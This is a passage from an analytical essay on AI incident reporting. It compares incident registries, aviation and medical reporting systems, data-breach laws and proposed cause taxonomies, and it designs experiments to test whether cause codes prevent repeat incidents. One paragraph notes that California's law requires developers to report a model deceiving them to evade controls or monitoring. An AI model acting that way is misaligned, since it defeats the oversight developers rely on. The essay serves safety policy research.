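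Among the registry's records in which a generative AI agent acted, 54 per cent of those with fully autonomous agents involved real harm, compared with 8 per cent of those with assistants. This difference reflects how events reached the registry more than it reflects the agents themselves, because 76 of the 83 assistant records came from researchers demonstrating or reporting a weakness, usually before anyone was hurt. The figures are therefore weak grounds for concluding that companies should give agents less freedom.

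One person assigned or settled the first labels, and a second person could see those labels while checking them, so there is no measure of coder agreement. The researchers work for a company that sells security products for agents, which they disclose as a conflict of interest.

### Lessons from aviation, medicine and data breaches

Supporters of AI incident databases often point to aviation. McGregor cites an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970 and credits it partly to the industry's shared records of accidents. Aircraft, navigation and pilot training also improved over those decades.

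The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) is a better comparison for routine incidents. It has received more than two million voluntary reports since 1975, according to Wei and Heim. NASA runs it because NASA doesn't regulate airlines. Staff remove identifying details, and the regulator generally can't use the reports to punish anyone. Wei and Heim conclude that the system has helped people learn about hazards that other sources missed. But voluntary reports don't reveal how often a problem occurs, so they can't be used to measure how much recurrence fell.

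American railways copied the design, with NASA again in charge, but their system did much worse. Only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some of those left because they thought it was ineffective. A good list of cause codes would not have fixed this, because most companies weren't reporting any incidents to code.

The Closed Claims Project in medicine is a more encouraging case. It pooled data from malpractice claims and turned it into advice on best practice, which Trout and colleagues say helped to reduce deaths sharply. This is close to what an AI incident database is supposed to do. But "helped" again allows for other causes, and several of them work for insurers, which would benefit from pooled data on AI. The case also doesn't show whether coding the claims helped beyond letting experts read many similar ones together.

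The firmest figure comes from a 2023 study of data breaches by Kesari, which Wei and Heim cite. It found that laws requiring companies to report breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by 10.1 per cent on average. Some states had exempted encrypted data, and companies there failed to report thefts even when the encryption key was also stolen. States that closed this loophole had 13.1 per cent fewer complaints about breaches.

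That is evidence that mandatory reporting can reduce harm, but not that coding the causes does. The laws may have worked because companies became more careful to avoid having to report a breach. If so, a regulator could get the same benefit from a form that had no question about causes.

### What reporting rules ask about causes

Sidhu and colleagues compare three official or proposed schemes for reporting AI incidents. None of the questions they describe about causes uses the categories of specification, robustness or assurance.

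The European Commission's template for serious incidents has the fewest categories. Companies answer two open questions at first and give root causes only in the final report. Sidhu and colleagues warn that open questions with little guidance can produce uninformative answers unless a formal investigation follows. A fixed list would make the answers easier to compare, but companies choosing from it early would often be guessing.

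The OECD's reporting framework has more structure. Reporters say whether the AI system was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and can choose categories such as human error, intentional misuse and overreliance on the system. They can also describe failures in the data, the model or the wider system. The framework covers some of the actions of people around a model, which the alignment categories tend to leave out.

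*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) states that its framework gives no specific guidance on preventive or corrective action. It suggests that separate guidelines could collect more information about causes from people with privileged access. The framework has 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, chosen from 88 candidates in four existing resources. A criterion qualified if it appeared in at least three of the four resources or added something essential. This is a reasonable way to make records compatible, but it selects the questions people already ask, whether or not the answers have ever helped prevent an incident.

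The third scheme, CSET's proposal for mandatory reporting in the United States, would collect technical data and the circumstances of an incident. It would also set up an independent agency to uncover facts that nobody could know when the report was filed. The proposal deals with the main weakness of CSET's first taxonomy, in which students had to infer causes from news stories. The agency would need to be separate from any regulator that can impose fines, if Wei and Heim are right that people report less candidly when a report could lead to punishment.

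California's law on advanced AI comes closest to the concerns of alignment researchers. It requires developers to report, among other events, a model deceiving them to get around their controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. An alignment researcher might see this as both a specification failure and an assurance failure. But the law uses the deception to decide whether the developer must report, not to classify why the incident happened.

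The AI Incident Database (AIID), which once hosted the categories as a field, now has a policy for accepting new taxonomies. The *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025) requires definitions clear enough to settle disputes and a reasonable number of categories, "not so few as to limit utility". It gives preference to taxonomies that someone will maintain and apply to new incidents. The first edition of CSET's taxonomy would have trouble meeting most of these criteria. However, the policy doesn't require a taxonomy to record causes or corrective actions, so a taxonomy could satisfy it and still be of no use for prevention.

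It also says that categories should not blame the parties involved. That is sensible for a public database built on allegations, but someone has to take responsibility for the repair to prevent a recurrence. A record could assign that responsibility to a role, such as "whoever approves changes to the system prompt", without saying that the person in it was at fault.

### The comparison that would settle it

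Neither Popchanovska and colleagues nor Kumar and colleagues measured recurrence. The evidence from aviation, medicine and data breaches is about reporting as a whole and doesn't compare different sets of cause codes. So it can't show whether a company using the alignment categories would have more or fewer repeat incidents than one using software codes or no codes.

The most convincing study would be an experiment in which a large company randomly assigned its engineering teams to four ways of coding incidents: the three alignment categories, software component codes, organisational codes such as those in HFACS, or no codes. All four groups would write the same kind of explanation of each incident, so that any difference between them came from the codes. The researchers would assign whole teams, because an engineer who switched between schemes would still remember the earlier one.

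Researchers would also have to define a repeat in advance. They would find almost no repeats if a second bad prompt edit counted only when it removed the same line, but almost every incident would be a repeat if any bad output counted. Judges who didn't know which scheme a team had used could decide whether two incidents shared a contributing factor that the first review should have caught. The researchers would compare repeats per million requests, because a team whose product received twice as many requests would probably have more incidents even if its reviews improved.

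The experiment would need many incidents. Suppose 20 per cent of incidents recur within a year when teams use no codes, and a good scheme would reduce this to 15 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the researchers would need 7.84 × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.85) / 0.05², or roughly 900 incidents in each group. Four groups would need 3,600 incidents, and more in practice because incidents within a team resemble one another.

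The AIID is too small to test whether the categories help prevent recurrence, and nobody can assign its incidents to groups after the fact. A cloud company could run such a test. The Microsoft inference service that Ranganathan and colleagues studied had 156 fairly serious incidents in three months, so six services of that size would have about 3,700 in a year. But most of those would be outages and delays, and a scheme that prevented repeated timeouts might not prevent repeated bad advice.

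A before-and-after comparison would be easier but misleading. Companies tend to change their methods after an unusually bad year, and the next year would probably be better even without the change. Regulators could do more by introducing questions about causes at different times in different places. Researchers could then look for a change in each place, much as they use differences between state laws to study data breaches.

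A small study could test within weeks whether the categories help product teams find relevant incidents and plan useful tests. Researchers would give each team a description of a system it was about to build and an hour to search the AIID for relevant incidents. Some teams would filter by specification, robustness and assurance, some by finer technical codes, and some would use only the search box. Independent experts would count the relevant incidents each team found and the useful tests it added to its plans. If the teams using only the search box did just as well, it would be hard to justify paying anyone to apply the codes for this purpose.
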